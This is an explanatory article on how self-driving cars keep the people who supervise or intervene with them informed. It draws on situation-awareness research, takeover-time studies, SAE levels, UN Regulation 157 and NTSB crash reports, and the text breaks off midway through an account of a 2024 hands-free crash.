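# Transparency for the people who supervise self-driving cars: situation awareness and safe intervention

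## Who steps in when a self-driving car needs help, and what must they be able to see?

Self-driving cars do some or all of the driving, but people still have to step in. Some sit at the wheel and supervise, or wait to take over when the car signals. Test drivers supervise versions still in development, remote staff send guidance to driverless cars, and police officers and firefighters deal with these cars at emergencies. All of them are interveners, people who may have to change what the car does. Operator transparency is how much the responsible person can see of the system's state, its reasons, its limits and what it will do next, in time to act. Much of the theory comes from aviation and military robotics.

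### A lane closes ahead

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 60 km/h in the right-hand lane of a city road. Two hundred metres ahead, or twelve seconds away at that speed, a road crew has closed the lane with a slanting row of cones. A police officer is waving traffic into the lane to the left, where a van is coming up from behind. The crew arrived this morning, so the car's map does not show the closure.

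Suppose the car has Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. The driver can see the cones through the windscreen, but she can't necessarily tell whether the system has detected them. For most of those twelve seconds, the car may behave the same way whether it is about to change lanes or hit the cones. She can brake or steer at any time, and the system will hand over control at once. But if she waits to find out what the car will do, she uses up the time she would need to correct it.

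The driver of a Level 3 car may have been reading, which the design allows. The system monitors the road, and when it cannot continue driving, it issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control. Her time budget is the time between that signal and when the car would reach the cones. She has the same wheel and brake as the Level 2 driver, but she may not yet know about the cones, the officer or the van.

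A test driver has the same duties as a Level 2 driver, in a car that its developer may intend to run without a driver. She can see the cones and overrule the system. But because the software is still changing, how it handled cones last week is a weaker guide to how it will handle them today.

When a driverless car stops short of traffic cones, it can message a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives it information or advice while it does the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the familiar level numbers, describes nearly the same case. A driverless car signals that it cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and a person elsewhere supplies a new path around them. The assistant depends on what the car's cameras and messages convey. She does not brake or steer, because SAE International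 treats that as a separate activity called remote driving.

The police officer has the best view of the site but can see the least of what the automation is doing. He can wave, shout or step into the road, but from the kerb he may be unable to tell whether the software can interpret his hand signals or whether anyone elsewhere is following the scene. SAE International does not include an officer directing traffic among its five kinds of human user (driver, passenger, the person ready to take over, dispatcher and remote assistant). It mentions him in a note as someone who creates conditions for the car to sense, for instance by announcing over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign.

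### Who watches the road, and who handles failure

SAE International, an association of engineers, rates driving automation on a scale from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automation that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could. The current edition of the scale, issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). The differences between levels that matter to anyone who may have to intervene are who watches the road and who handles failures.

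| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who handles a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | The system | The system | The driver, after a takeover request or an obvious fault in the car |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system, within set conditions |

A Level 2 driver must monitor the driving, whereas a Level 3 driver need only be receptive. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which people can become aware of without having monitored it. A Level 3 driver must be receptive to takeover requests and to evident failures, such as a burst tyre that drags the car sideways, but she isn't expected to notice that the glass has dropped out of a door mirror. The driver in the scene above has therefore neglected nothing by not knowing about the cones. A safe takeover depends on the request coming early enough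 and on what she can take in after it, which is why researchers have put so much work into measuring takeover times.

At Level 4, nobody in the car has to respond if the system cannot continue. The system must itself bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, for example on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. SAE International defines remote assistance as help that lets the trip continue, but an assistant who sends a stopped car forward is also making a safety decision.

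The levels also reflect what a manufacturer intends, which may differ from what people do. A Level 2 driver who stops watching still has the role of driver, and a Level 3 driver who falls asleep is still the person designated to take over. A system designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even though the test driver must supervise it constantly, as a Level 2 driver would. The scale assigns responsibility without specifying what the responsible person must be able to see. SAE International expects manufacturers to explain a feature's limits, for example in the owner's manual, but the taxonomy imposes no requirements, so a system could be classified as Level 2 even if its dashboard showed the driver nothing.

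One car can offer several levels of automation on the same trip. SAE International describes a vehicle with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4. Its driver needs mode awareness, which means knowing which function is active and which part of the driving is hers. If the car switched from the traffic-jam feature to highway assistance a minute before the cones, she is now responsible for spotting them, but she can't tell this from the view through the windscreen.

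### Situation awareness

The usual account of what the person who steps in must know to act well goes back to the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. It divides situation awareness into three levels, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* lists as the perception of elements in the environment, the comprehension of their meaning and the projection of their likely future status.

At the closed lane, perception means seeing the cones, the officer and the van. Comprehension means understanding that the cones slant across the lane because it ends, and that the officer is signalling the driver to move left. Projection means predicting that the van will be alongside when the lane runs out, so the driver should slow down and merge behind it. A driver who looks up from a book may see the cones, the officer and the van at a glance and still not know how fast the van is approaching. *Toward a Theory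 of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) treats attention and working memory as critical limits on what operators can acquire and interpret, and adding a screen does not remove those limits.

In an automated car, the situation the driver must be aware of includes the automation. The Level 2 driver has to perceive that the system is on, comprehend that it has not detected the cones, and project that it will therefore hold its lane. She can see the road for herself, but she depends largely on what the system's makers chose to show her about the system, at least until the car does something.

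### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory with robots and unmanned vehicles in mind, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) worked out what such a display would have to contain. They defined transparency as an interface's ability to let an operator comprehend an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. They adapted Endsley's three-part scheme, which describes an operator's situation awareness, to specify what the machine's display should show.

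The first part of their model covers the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. In the Level 2 car, that might be an arrow on the dashboard showing a planned move to the left lane. The second part covers the system's reasoning, including the constraints it is working under. If the display showed cones across the right lane and a van in the left one, the driver could see why the arrow is there. If the cones were missing from the display, she would know that she should take over. The last part covers what the system expects to happen, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty. The display might show a merge behind the van, with a warning that the system cannot interpret the officer's signals.

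How much each of the three kinds of information matters depends on the person. A Level 3 driver who receives only a takeover request knows that the system is handing back control, but with a reason ("lane closed ahead"), the driver would also know where to look. The remote assistant needs to know why the car has stopped and what it will do with her answer. The officer might only need to know whether the car is about to move.

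In Endsley's model, comprehension builds on perception, and projection builds on comprehension. Chen and colleagues argued that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning in between, which suits a twelve-second problem. They also argued that transparency should calibrate trust rather than simply raise it, so that people accept the automation's choice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. If a system is unreliable, seeing more of it should make people trust it less.

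The driver can therefore fail at the cones in several ways. She can leave the system alone when it is about to hit them. This is overreliance, which means depending on automation beyond what it can do. She can seize the wheel from a car that was about to merge correctly. Or she can be right to override but do it badly, by swerving into the van. A good display should make all of these failures rarer. However, Chen and colleagues expected more information to raise mental workload, the share of a person's limited attention and thinking capacity that a task takes up, because the operator has more to read. They suggested that the machine could offset part of this by calculating the chances of success so the operator doesn't have to.

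There is some evidence for the model. In later work, Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported that operators' performance consistently improved across simulation experiments as the agents became more transparent. But those agents were an autonomous squad member and a planning system for unmanned vehicles. The result may not carry over to someone who has a van alongside and a few seconds to decide, so separate tests are needed for cars.

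### What operator transparency is not

People also use "transparency" for explanations that investigators extract after a crash. A log showing that the software classified the cones as litter helps an engineer fix the fault and perhaps helps a court assign blame. But even an excellent explanation at that stage is too late for the driver, who needed to know about the error ten seconds before the impact.

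Public disclosure by companies is another kind of transparency, and it does little for the person who has to intervene. A firm could publish its crash figures, its safety case and the number of its remote staff, and its drivers would still not know whether their car had detected the traffic cones ahead. A secretive company could also build an excellent dashboard into its product. Regulators and voters still have good reasons to want disclosure.

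The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has built this separation into a standard. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of an action, in a form meaningful to the recipient. Because what is meaningful depends on the recipient, the draft grades a system separately for five audiences: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each grade runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). The published version, IEEE 7001-2021, keeps the five audiences, as the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains.

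Winfield and colleagues printed an abbreviated version, for robots, of the grades for accident investigators. These grades rise from a device that records the surroundings, to logs of sensor inputs and high-level decisions, and then to logs of the reasons for those decisions and tools for visualising them. For users, grade 1 is a manual and grade 2 is an interactive visualisation or simulation. Grade 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and grade 4 is one that answers "what would you do if … ?". The draft did not define grade 5 for users. The grades for each audience are independent, so a car could earn a 5 for investigators and a 1 for its driver. It would comply with the draft if it reached grade 1 for a single audience.

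Grading transparency by audience is sensible, but the grades for users fit the closed lane badly. The driver read the manual months ago, if at all. An explanation of what the car just did comes only after the action, and no driver will ask the car hypothetical questions while a van is approaching. None of these grades requires a continuous display of what the machine is doing now, though in an example about a hospital cleaning robot, lights and sounds that show its current activity count towards transparency for the public. Remote assistants and police officers also have no category of their own. The assistant would presumably count as a user and the officer as a bystander, although the officer has duties at the scene that no bystander has.

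### The argument for transparency, and its weak link

Drivers of ordinary cars manage without any of this, so why should automation create the need? The basic argument runs as follows.

1. To intervene well, a person has to understand the situation, including what the car is about to do.
2. Understanding requires information.
3. Driving by hand supplies much of that information as a by-product, and automation removes it.
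4. So the system has to supply on purpose what it took away.

The first premise is a little too strong, because anyone can brake hard without understanding much about the situation, and sometimes that is the right response. But braking hard is a poor response when traffic is close behind, and it doesn't help a remote assistant whose car has already stopped.

The main source for the third premise is the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), published in a Royal Society journal in 1990, starts with an example from aviation. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, which should have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated. A pilot flying by hand would have had to hold that correction personally. When the autopilot reached its limit, the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft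 rolled and dived 31,500 feet before it recovered. In a car, this would be a silent failure, meaning one with no warning or takeover request.

Norman blamed poor feedback rather than "overautomation". He supported this with a thought experiment in which a captain hands control to the autopilot on one flight and to the first officer on another. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automatic in both cases. The first officer, however, would probably mention that he kept having to correct more and more, and wonder aloud what was going on, while the autopilot would make its corrections without reporting them. The captain falls out of the loop only when the autopilot is flying, and then no longer follows the flight closely enough to step in well. Norman thought designers leave feedback out partly from insensitivity and partly because the automation works without it. He considered the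 automation of his day too capable to leave the work to people, but not capable enough to handle every abnormality or to keep its operators informed the way a colleague would.

The point applies directly to cars. In an example from SAE International, a faulty brake pulls a Level 2 car to the left, and the driver notices the drift and corrects it. If the steering compensates the way Norman's autopilots did, the car may not drift, and the driver would miss that sign of the fault.

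But Norman's own cases pose the main difficulty for the argument, because they show that crews can miss information that is available to them. Autopilots of that kind moved the pilots' real controls, so the crew could see the turned control wheel. In another of his cases, a fuel leak, the wheel was turned to one side while the autopilot held the aircraft level, and neither pilot noticed until the flight engineer remarked on an odd fuel reading. Norman then took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also missed the wheel, although he had read the report of the incident. Norman conceded that the crews in all three of his case studies had enough information, in the technical sense, but nothing and no one drew their attention to it. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to make machines do that well, and gave alarms that went off at fixed thresholds as an example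 of doing it badly.

A person can also receive information and still fail to interpret it or act on it. Norman's remaining case, a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979, involved no automation. The first officer saw that the approach was too low and told the captain, who did not reply. The captain may already have been dead, but he hardly ever replied to such calls, so the first officer did not take his silence as a sign of trouble. Even recognising trouble may not be enough. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation during simulated approaches, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and first officers were markedly reluctant to take control.

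A person may miss information that a system displays, misread it, or read it correctly and do nothing. For a long time, there was little evidence on whether displaying information in cars helps drivers respond. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) reviewed earlier studies of explanations in automated cars and reported no direct evidence yet that explanations improve drivers' situation awareness and, through it, the joint performance of driver and car.

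Every crash or near miss therefore raises the questions of whether the person lacked information and whether more of it would have changed what they did. These can be hard to separate. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant answered no, though the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US crash investigators. The investigators have not yet determined the cause. If the assistant had a poor view of the bus, a better one might have prevented the error. Otherwise the remedy must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the wording of the question or the time allowed for the answer.

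## How long does a driver need to understand the road before taking over?

On average, drivers in experiments start to steer or brake a little under three seconds after a takeover request. Understanding the traffic around the car takes longer. For example, people's judgement of how fast other cars are moving still improves after 12 seconds of looking. The difference matters most at Level 3, where the driver may be reading when the request comes.

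### From the alert to a steady car

The Level 3 driver approaching the cones first has to notice the alert. She looks up from her book, puts it down, and moves her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. She has to find the cones, the officer and the van, work out what they mean, decide whether to brake or merge, and act. Then she has to settle the car in its lane at a sensible speed. The steps overlap, so she may be holding the wheel while still looking for the van.

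Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, collects timings for several of these steps. In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers' eyes left the other task after about 0.5 seconds, their hands reached the wheel after 1.5 seconds, and they checked the mirrors after about 3 seconds. Other simulator work that Lu cites suggests that drivers may need 20 or even 40 seconds to stabilise the car fully. Real roads show a similar lag. Drivers there take at least 15 seconds to get back to watching the road ahead as they do in manual driving, according to a study that Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*

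### Why a quick reaction doesn't prove understanding

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) point out in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, that researchers measure "takeover time" in two ways. Some measure until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way. The review uses the second definition, partly because the time drivers take to get ready physically hardly changes from one traffic scenario to another. This suggests that drivers don't need to take in the traffic before putting their hands back on the wheel.

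The later moment is a better measure, but it doesn't prove understanding either, because a driver who jerks the wheel in alarm also turns it more than two degrees. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers made their first input after an average of 2.1 seconds with a time budget of five seconds, and after 2.9 seconds with a budget of seven. The average mirror check came at about 3 seconds, so many drivers seem to have begun steering or braking before they knew what was beside or behind them.

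Bazilinskyy and colleagues heard something similar from experts. They put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a car behind a mock steering wheel, while a hidden driver in front simulated the automation in real Dutch traffic jams. The assessors thought aloud, and one theme in the transcripts was that taking over is an immediate reflex. The reflex was probably safe enough for them because they had been watching the traffic all along, as instructed, whereas a driver reading a book has the same reflex but hasn't been watching the traffic.

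*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), another simulator study, tried to distinguish the speed of a takeover from its quality. Its 57 drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself along a motorway. Seven seconds before it would have run into a crash scene, the car beeped three times, and the driver had to change lanes to get past. Across 466 takeovers, greater situation awareness was associated with faster responses, especially reflexive ones. But takeover quality, measured by the drivers' own ratings and the car's path, was more closely related to spare capacity, which is how far a driver's ability exceeds the demands of the task.

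That result counts against the view that a good takeover depends mainly on awareness. One possible explanation is that every takeover called for the same lane change on a straight road, so after the first few the drivers had little left to work out. They also rated their own capability after each takeover, and a smooth one may have made them feel more capable. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a better-informed driver will steer better.

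### How long the first response takes

The usual figures come from a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019). According to a review by Liang and colleagues, the meta-analysis found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds over 520 cases, with means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each of those means covers a group of drivers, so individual times must have varied at least as much.

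According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues' summary of the meta-analysis, drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device, and when the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers tended to take longer when they had more time available, but they took over better. A slow response can therefore mean that the driver used the time to look around, so the fastest possible response may be the wrong design goal.

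Traffic matters too. In a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), younger drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any density. (Reading or holding a tablet would probably cost more, since the driver has to look up and put something down.)

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Liang and colleagues compare it with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, where drivers took 1.14 seconds on average. But those cars probably had test drivers who were already watching the road, so the comparison is weak evidence about a driver who was reading. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite other on-road work in which people also responded faster than in simulators, and faster again on later rides. Simulators may therefore overstate how long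 drivers take to make their first movement, but it is less clear whether they also overstate how long drivers take to understand the road.

Averages are a poor basis for a safety margin because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. A time budget that suits the average driver leaves many others without enough time.

### How a picture of the traffic builds up

Lu and two colleagues measured how well people understand the traffic around them after watching it for different lengths of time, which reaction times don't measure. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway on an ordinary monitor, from the driver's position and with mirrors. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. When the screen went black, the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster,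 or moving at the same speed.

The number of cars participants placed stopped getting much more accurate after about 7 seconds, and the cars' positions after around 12. Relative speed was still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the length of the longest clips, so the experiment can't show where the improvement would end. This order makes sense because people can see where a car is at a glance, but they have to find it first and then follow it for a while to judge its speed. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since participants divided their gaze about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors in seconds two to four and later looked mostly ahead.

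This order is unfortunate for the driver at the cones, because a safe merge depends on the van's speed, which she will judge well only after everything else. She also can't rely on her own sense of being ready, since people who felt they had too little time didn't place the cars noticeably worse than people who felt they had enough.

The test doesn't establish that every driver needs 20 seconds, and that figure shouldn't become a design standard. The participants had to remember every car, whereas a real driver can ignore the ones that aren't in her way, and some participants may have forgotten positions while they were still placing the cars. In other ways the test was easier than a takeover. Nobody was reading when the clip began, all the cars held a constant speed and stayed in lane, and the participants were aged 20 to 31 and came from an engineering university. Still, the result shows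 how little a driver is likely to know after three seconds.

In Lu's follow-up experiment, 32 people watched similar clips and this time also chose whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or leave the automation alone. Some clips showed a car ahead slowing to a standstill in their lane. After 9 seconds of viewing, they chose correctly in 75 per cent of the dangerous scenes. When they had only 1 second, they focused so much on the car ahead that they neglected the rear-view mirror. Similarly, a driver who looks up late at the closed lane might see the cones but miss the van.

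### How much time researchers recommend

A time budget must cover the takeover time plus a buffer in which the driver completes the manoeuvre. Many experimenters have used a budget of 7 seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers still had low situation awareness with that much time. In a simulator study by Samuel and colleagues (2016), drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they were driving themselves.

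Liang and colleagues tabulate the time budgets that different experimenters recommended, which range from 5 to 15 seconds. They subtract the takeover times and get an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of the time a driver needs comes after the moment that takeover studies usually measure.

If anything, these recommendations look low. In eight of the eleven experiments in the table, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. Comparing 4 seconds with 7 and recommending 7 shows that 4 is too short, but not that 7 is enough. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and recommended 10, which is better evidence for an upper limit, although they chose it for efficiency as well as safety.

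Liang and colleagues think a time budget can be too long. They hypothesize that the outcome improves as the budget grows, reaches a peak and then declines. They expect the decline to affect mostly comfort and efficiency, while safety stays high. The one safety concern is that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. In their review, they propose experiments to test the hypothesis.

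One proposal is for cars to predict each driver's takeover time, for instance from a camera that follows her gaze, and to set the time budget accordingly. That could help a slow driver, but only if the car detects the problem early enough to give her more time, and better predictions about the driver don't extend the limited range of a forward radar.

### What the seconds mean in metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 31.3 m/s (70 mph) towards a blocked lane and keeps that speed until the driver brakes. The distance she needs to stop is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* is her response time and *a* is the deceleration. Hard braking at 6 m/s² gives the following result.

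| Response time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 94 m | 82 m | 176 m |
| 10 s | 313 m | 82 m | 395 m |
| 20 s | 626 m | 82 m | 708 m |

At this speed, the car covers 219 metres in a 7-second budget. Braking takes 82 of those metres, which leaves the driver 4.4 seconds to look up, understand the road and press the pedal. The average driver in the takeover experiments would manage that. A driver who needs 5 seconds would reach the obstacle at about 54 km/h.

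She could change lanes instead, which may take less distance than stopping. But she would need to know whether the next lane is free, and she is less likely to know that than anything else about the road.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The table assumes that the car does not slow itself down, which international rules for Level 3 cars don't allow. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems on roads that separate opposing traffic and ban pedestrians and cyclists. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but a system that exceeds 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while bringing the car to a stop. The text is still changing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a UN working party sent a package of supplements for nine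 regulations, including this one, to a vote in June 2026.

If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a standstill. It must keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless it has a severe failure, in which case it may start at once. At 70 mph, the car travels 313 metres in 10 seconds. The regulation's target is a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre. Stopping at that rate adds about 122 metres, for a total of roughly 435 metres from request to standstill.

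That is more than the 395 metres for a driver who responds after 10 seconds, but well short of the 708 metres for one who takes 20. However, the driver isn't guaranteed 10 seconds. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the event. For an unplanned event, such as road construction (the regulation's example), it must issue the request when it detects the event, so if the sensors detect the cones at 200 metres, the driver has 200 metres in which to respond.

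The driver's main protection is therefore a separate requirement that the system be able to stop on its own for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. The car should be able to operate safely without her help while she is taking over.

This gives drivers an odd incentive to delay. If a driver ignores the request, a working system stays in charge for at least 10 more seconds, barring a severe failure, but if she grabs the wheel after two seconds, she can switch it off. Before handing over control, the system has to confirm that she is attentive, but looking mainly at the road ahead is enough, even if she hasn't seen the van. Emergency braking stays active afterwards, which helps more with the cones than with a car coming up from behind.

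As for what the driver must be told, the regulation requires the car to show:

- whether the system is on, with a signal near her line of sight that changes when a request begins
- any failure that stops the system from meeting the rules
- the takeover request itself, by light and by sound or vibration, in a more insistent form that includes vibration after 4 seconds at the latest
- an automatic stop, an emergency manoeuvre or a lane change.

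Films and games on the car's own screens must stop as soon as the request begins. These requirements help the driver notice the request and know which mode the car is in, but they don't include telling the driver why the car is handing over or what is around it. A manufacturer could add the reason, and a good manufacturer presumably would.

The car must also check throughout the drive that the driver is available, using at least two signs from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. A driver absorbed in a novel could pass this check, as the regulation intends.

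### When no request comes

All of this assumes the car detects its own limit. In a silent failure, the car gives no warning, so the driver can rely only on what she already knows about the road and the system.

Drivers often have very little time. If the lane-keeping function switches off without warning at 70 mph and the car drifts at an angle of one degree, a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would reach the line in about 1.6 seconds. That is less than the average response time to a loud request to take over, and here the driver also has to notice the drift. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes an experiment of this kind in which 75 per cent of participants failed to prevent a lane departure. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarises other experiments, in which drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly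 to silent lane-keeping failures and strayed out of lane more often. Drivers also braked later after silent failures than they did when driving manually.

The driver can feel or see the car drift when the steering fails, but when the system fails to detect an object, the only clue is that the car hasn't slowed down yet. To recognise this failure, the driver must have seen the object and know roughly when the system would normally brake for it. This is probably one reason why keeping one's eyes on the road isn't enough for a timely response, as *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* concludes.

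*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reproduces this harder case in an experiment. In every automated trial, the car headed towards a side collision with a motorcycle, as if a Level 2 system had failed to detect it. A second motorcycle rode past without conflict, and the researchers varied the position of the dangerous one so that participants couldn't learn where to look. They also told participants beforehand that the automation was still in development, might detect objects wrongly and could cause a collision. This is a fair way to study how people use their control. But an owner whose car has driven without error for months has much less reason to expect trouble, so the response times are best treated as a lower bound for such drivers.

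At Level 3, the driver is allowed to look away, so if the car fails to perceive something and gives no warning, no one may be watching to catch the failure. Regulation 157 requires the system to check itself continuously, but these checks are more likely to detect a broken sensor than a lorry that a working sensor has misread.

### Should a Level 3 car rely on its driver?

Information during the drive can shorten the time a driver needs to rebuild her understanding of the road. If she already knows that a van is closing in on the left, she only has to check that it is still there. A display could give her the van's relative speed, which she would otherwise need many seconds to judge. An early prompt to look up could let her start rebuilding her understanding before the takeover request. But she still has to look, decide and move, and no display shortens the braking distance. If she has a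 time budget of 5 seconds at 70 mph and means to stop, she must brake within 2.4 seconds, which is less than the average takeover time. She may well lack information in that situation, but having more would hardly change the outcome.

Supporters of Level 3 can point out that most drivers respond in time in experiments that give them a reasonable amount of time, and that people on real roads seem to get quicker with practice. Many handovers are also predictable, because the end of the motorway is known in advance. A person at the wheel can deal with an officer's hand signals or an unusual diversion that would otherwise leave the car stranded in a live lane. And under the UN rules, a driver's failure to respond shouldn't be disastrous, because the car stops by itself.

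The case against Level 3 is that some drivers take much longer than most to respond, some act quickly but before they understand the road, and some failures come without warning. Careful drivers might also not use the freedom Level 3 gives them to look away from the road. The assessors in Bazilinskyy and colleagues' study kept scanning the traffic and took control 43 times without being asked. They had been told to monitor, so this is weak evidence about ordinary owners, but if safe use requires constant watching, a Level 3 car has little advantage over a Level 2 car.

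On this evidence, a Level 3 car can reasonably rely on its driver to continue a trip that the system can't finish, if the takeover request comes early and the car can stop safely without her. It shouldn't rely on her to prevent a crash a few seconds away. The UN rules mostly follow that division, but they allow her to switch the system off before she understands the reason for the takeover request.

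## Why do drivers who are meant to supervise the car stop watching?

A driver who supervises a Level 2 car watches for failures that rarely happen. Her attention drifts when nothing happens, each trip without a failure gives her more reason to trust the car, and once she stops steering, she loses much of what kept her aware of the road. These problems usually occur together but have different remedies. Some drivers keep watching and see the hazard but still do nothing, because they expect the car to handle it.

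### Why attention drifts

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, fades over time. Psychologists have known this since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. A driver supervising a self-driving car on a quiet motorway has a similar job, with far fewer events to report.

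When hazards are rare, people also miss more of them even while looking at the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report on two crashes with Ford's hands-free system, cites two relevant laboratory experiments. Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed people short clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger participants needed about a quarter of a second to spot hazards with 80 per cent accuracy, and older ones needed less than half a second. Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) put hazards in only 1 per cent of the scenes, and participants with a brief view missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials. Nobody was driving in these experiments, so the exact figures won't carry over to the road. But a driver who glances up at a road she expects to be empty is probably also more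 likely to miss a hazard.

The NTSB distinguishes mind-wandering, which drivers don't choose, from deliberate misuse such as texting, but a bored driver can easily go from one to the other.

### Why trust grows

It is partly reasonable for drivers to trust the car more after each uneventful trip, because each trip is evidence that the car can cope. But it is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a driver has made 300 trips without a failure. By a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trips), she can be 95 per cent confident only that the car fails on fewer than 1 trip in 100. A failure rate of 1 in 100 would be far too high for a car that nobody is watching. Her trips are also evidence only about the situations she has met, and she may never have come up behind a stopped car at motorway speed.

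Drivers seem to relax as the automation improves. According to the NTSB, Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that one manufacturer's later systems, which steered for longer without a break, led drivers to do considerably more things unrelated to driving than its earlier systems did.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. Owners of all three makes said they were more likely to do things other than driving when the system was on, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving by hand. Between 12 and 52 per cent of owners, depending on the make, were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. More comfortable owners also reported doing more of these other activities, although a survey can't show which came first.

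### What the driver loses with the steering

A driver who steers has to keep noticing where the road goes and what the traffic is doing. When the car steers, she can still see all of this but no longer needs it to steer. Norman argued that autopilots give too little feedback. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) examined how automation affects the person's understanding of the situation.

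Endsley and Kiris gave people a car-navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The program's role varied from none, with participants making every choice themselves, to full control, with participants only watching. When the program failed and participants had to decide alone, those who had only been watching took longer. They had taken in the information on the screen about as well as the others, but they understood less of what it meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively using information to passively receiving it.

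Participants chose routes on a computer, which is very different from steering in traffic. Still, the result casts doubt on solving the problem by keeping drivers' eyes on the road, because the participants had seen the information and it did not help them enough.

One remedy is to have drivers share the steering with the system. Fuchs and colleagues (2024), whom the NTSB cites, found that this keeps drivers more engaged, even though the car holds its lane less precisely. Drivers can feel that the car is imperfect, which discourages them from relying on it. But this works only while their hands are on the wheel, and manufacturers now sell hands-free systems.

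### Two crashes in hands-free mode

BlueCruise is Ford's Level 2 system. On highways that Ford has mapped for it, drivers may take their hands off the wheel while a camera on the steering column tracks their gaze. In 2024 two Mustang Mach-E cars in this mode hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart, killing three people in total.

On 24 February, a 44-year-old man was travelling through San Antonio in a Ford at just under 75 mph, about 5 mph over the limit. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane ahead of him. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for some 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford saw the Honda and changed lanes.

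The man was following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. His car sounded a chime and displayed a message telling him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash, and again 8 seconds before. In the last five seconds he looked in turn at:

- the screen for 1.4 seconds, then the road for 0.4
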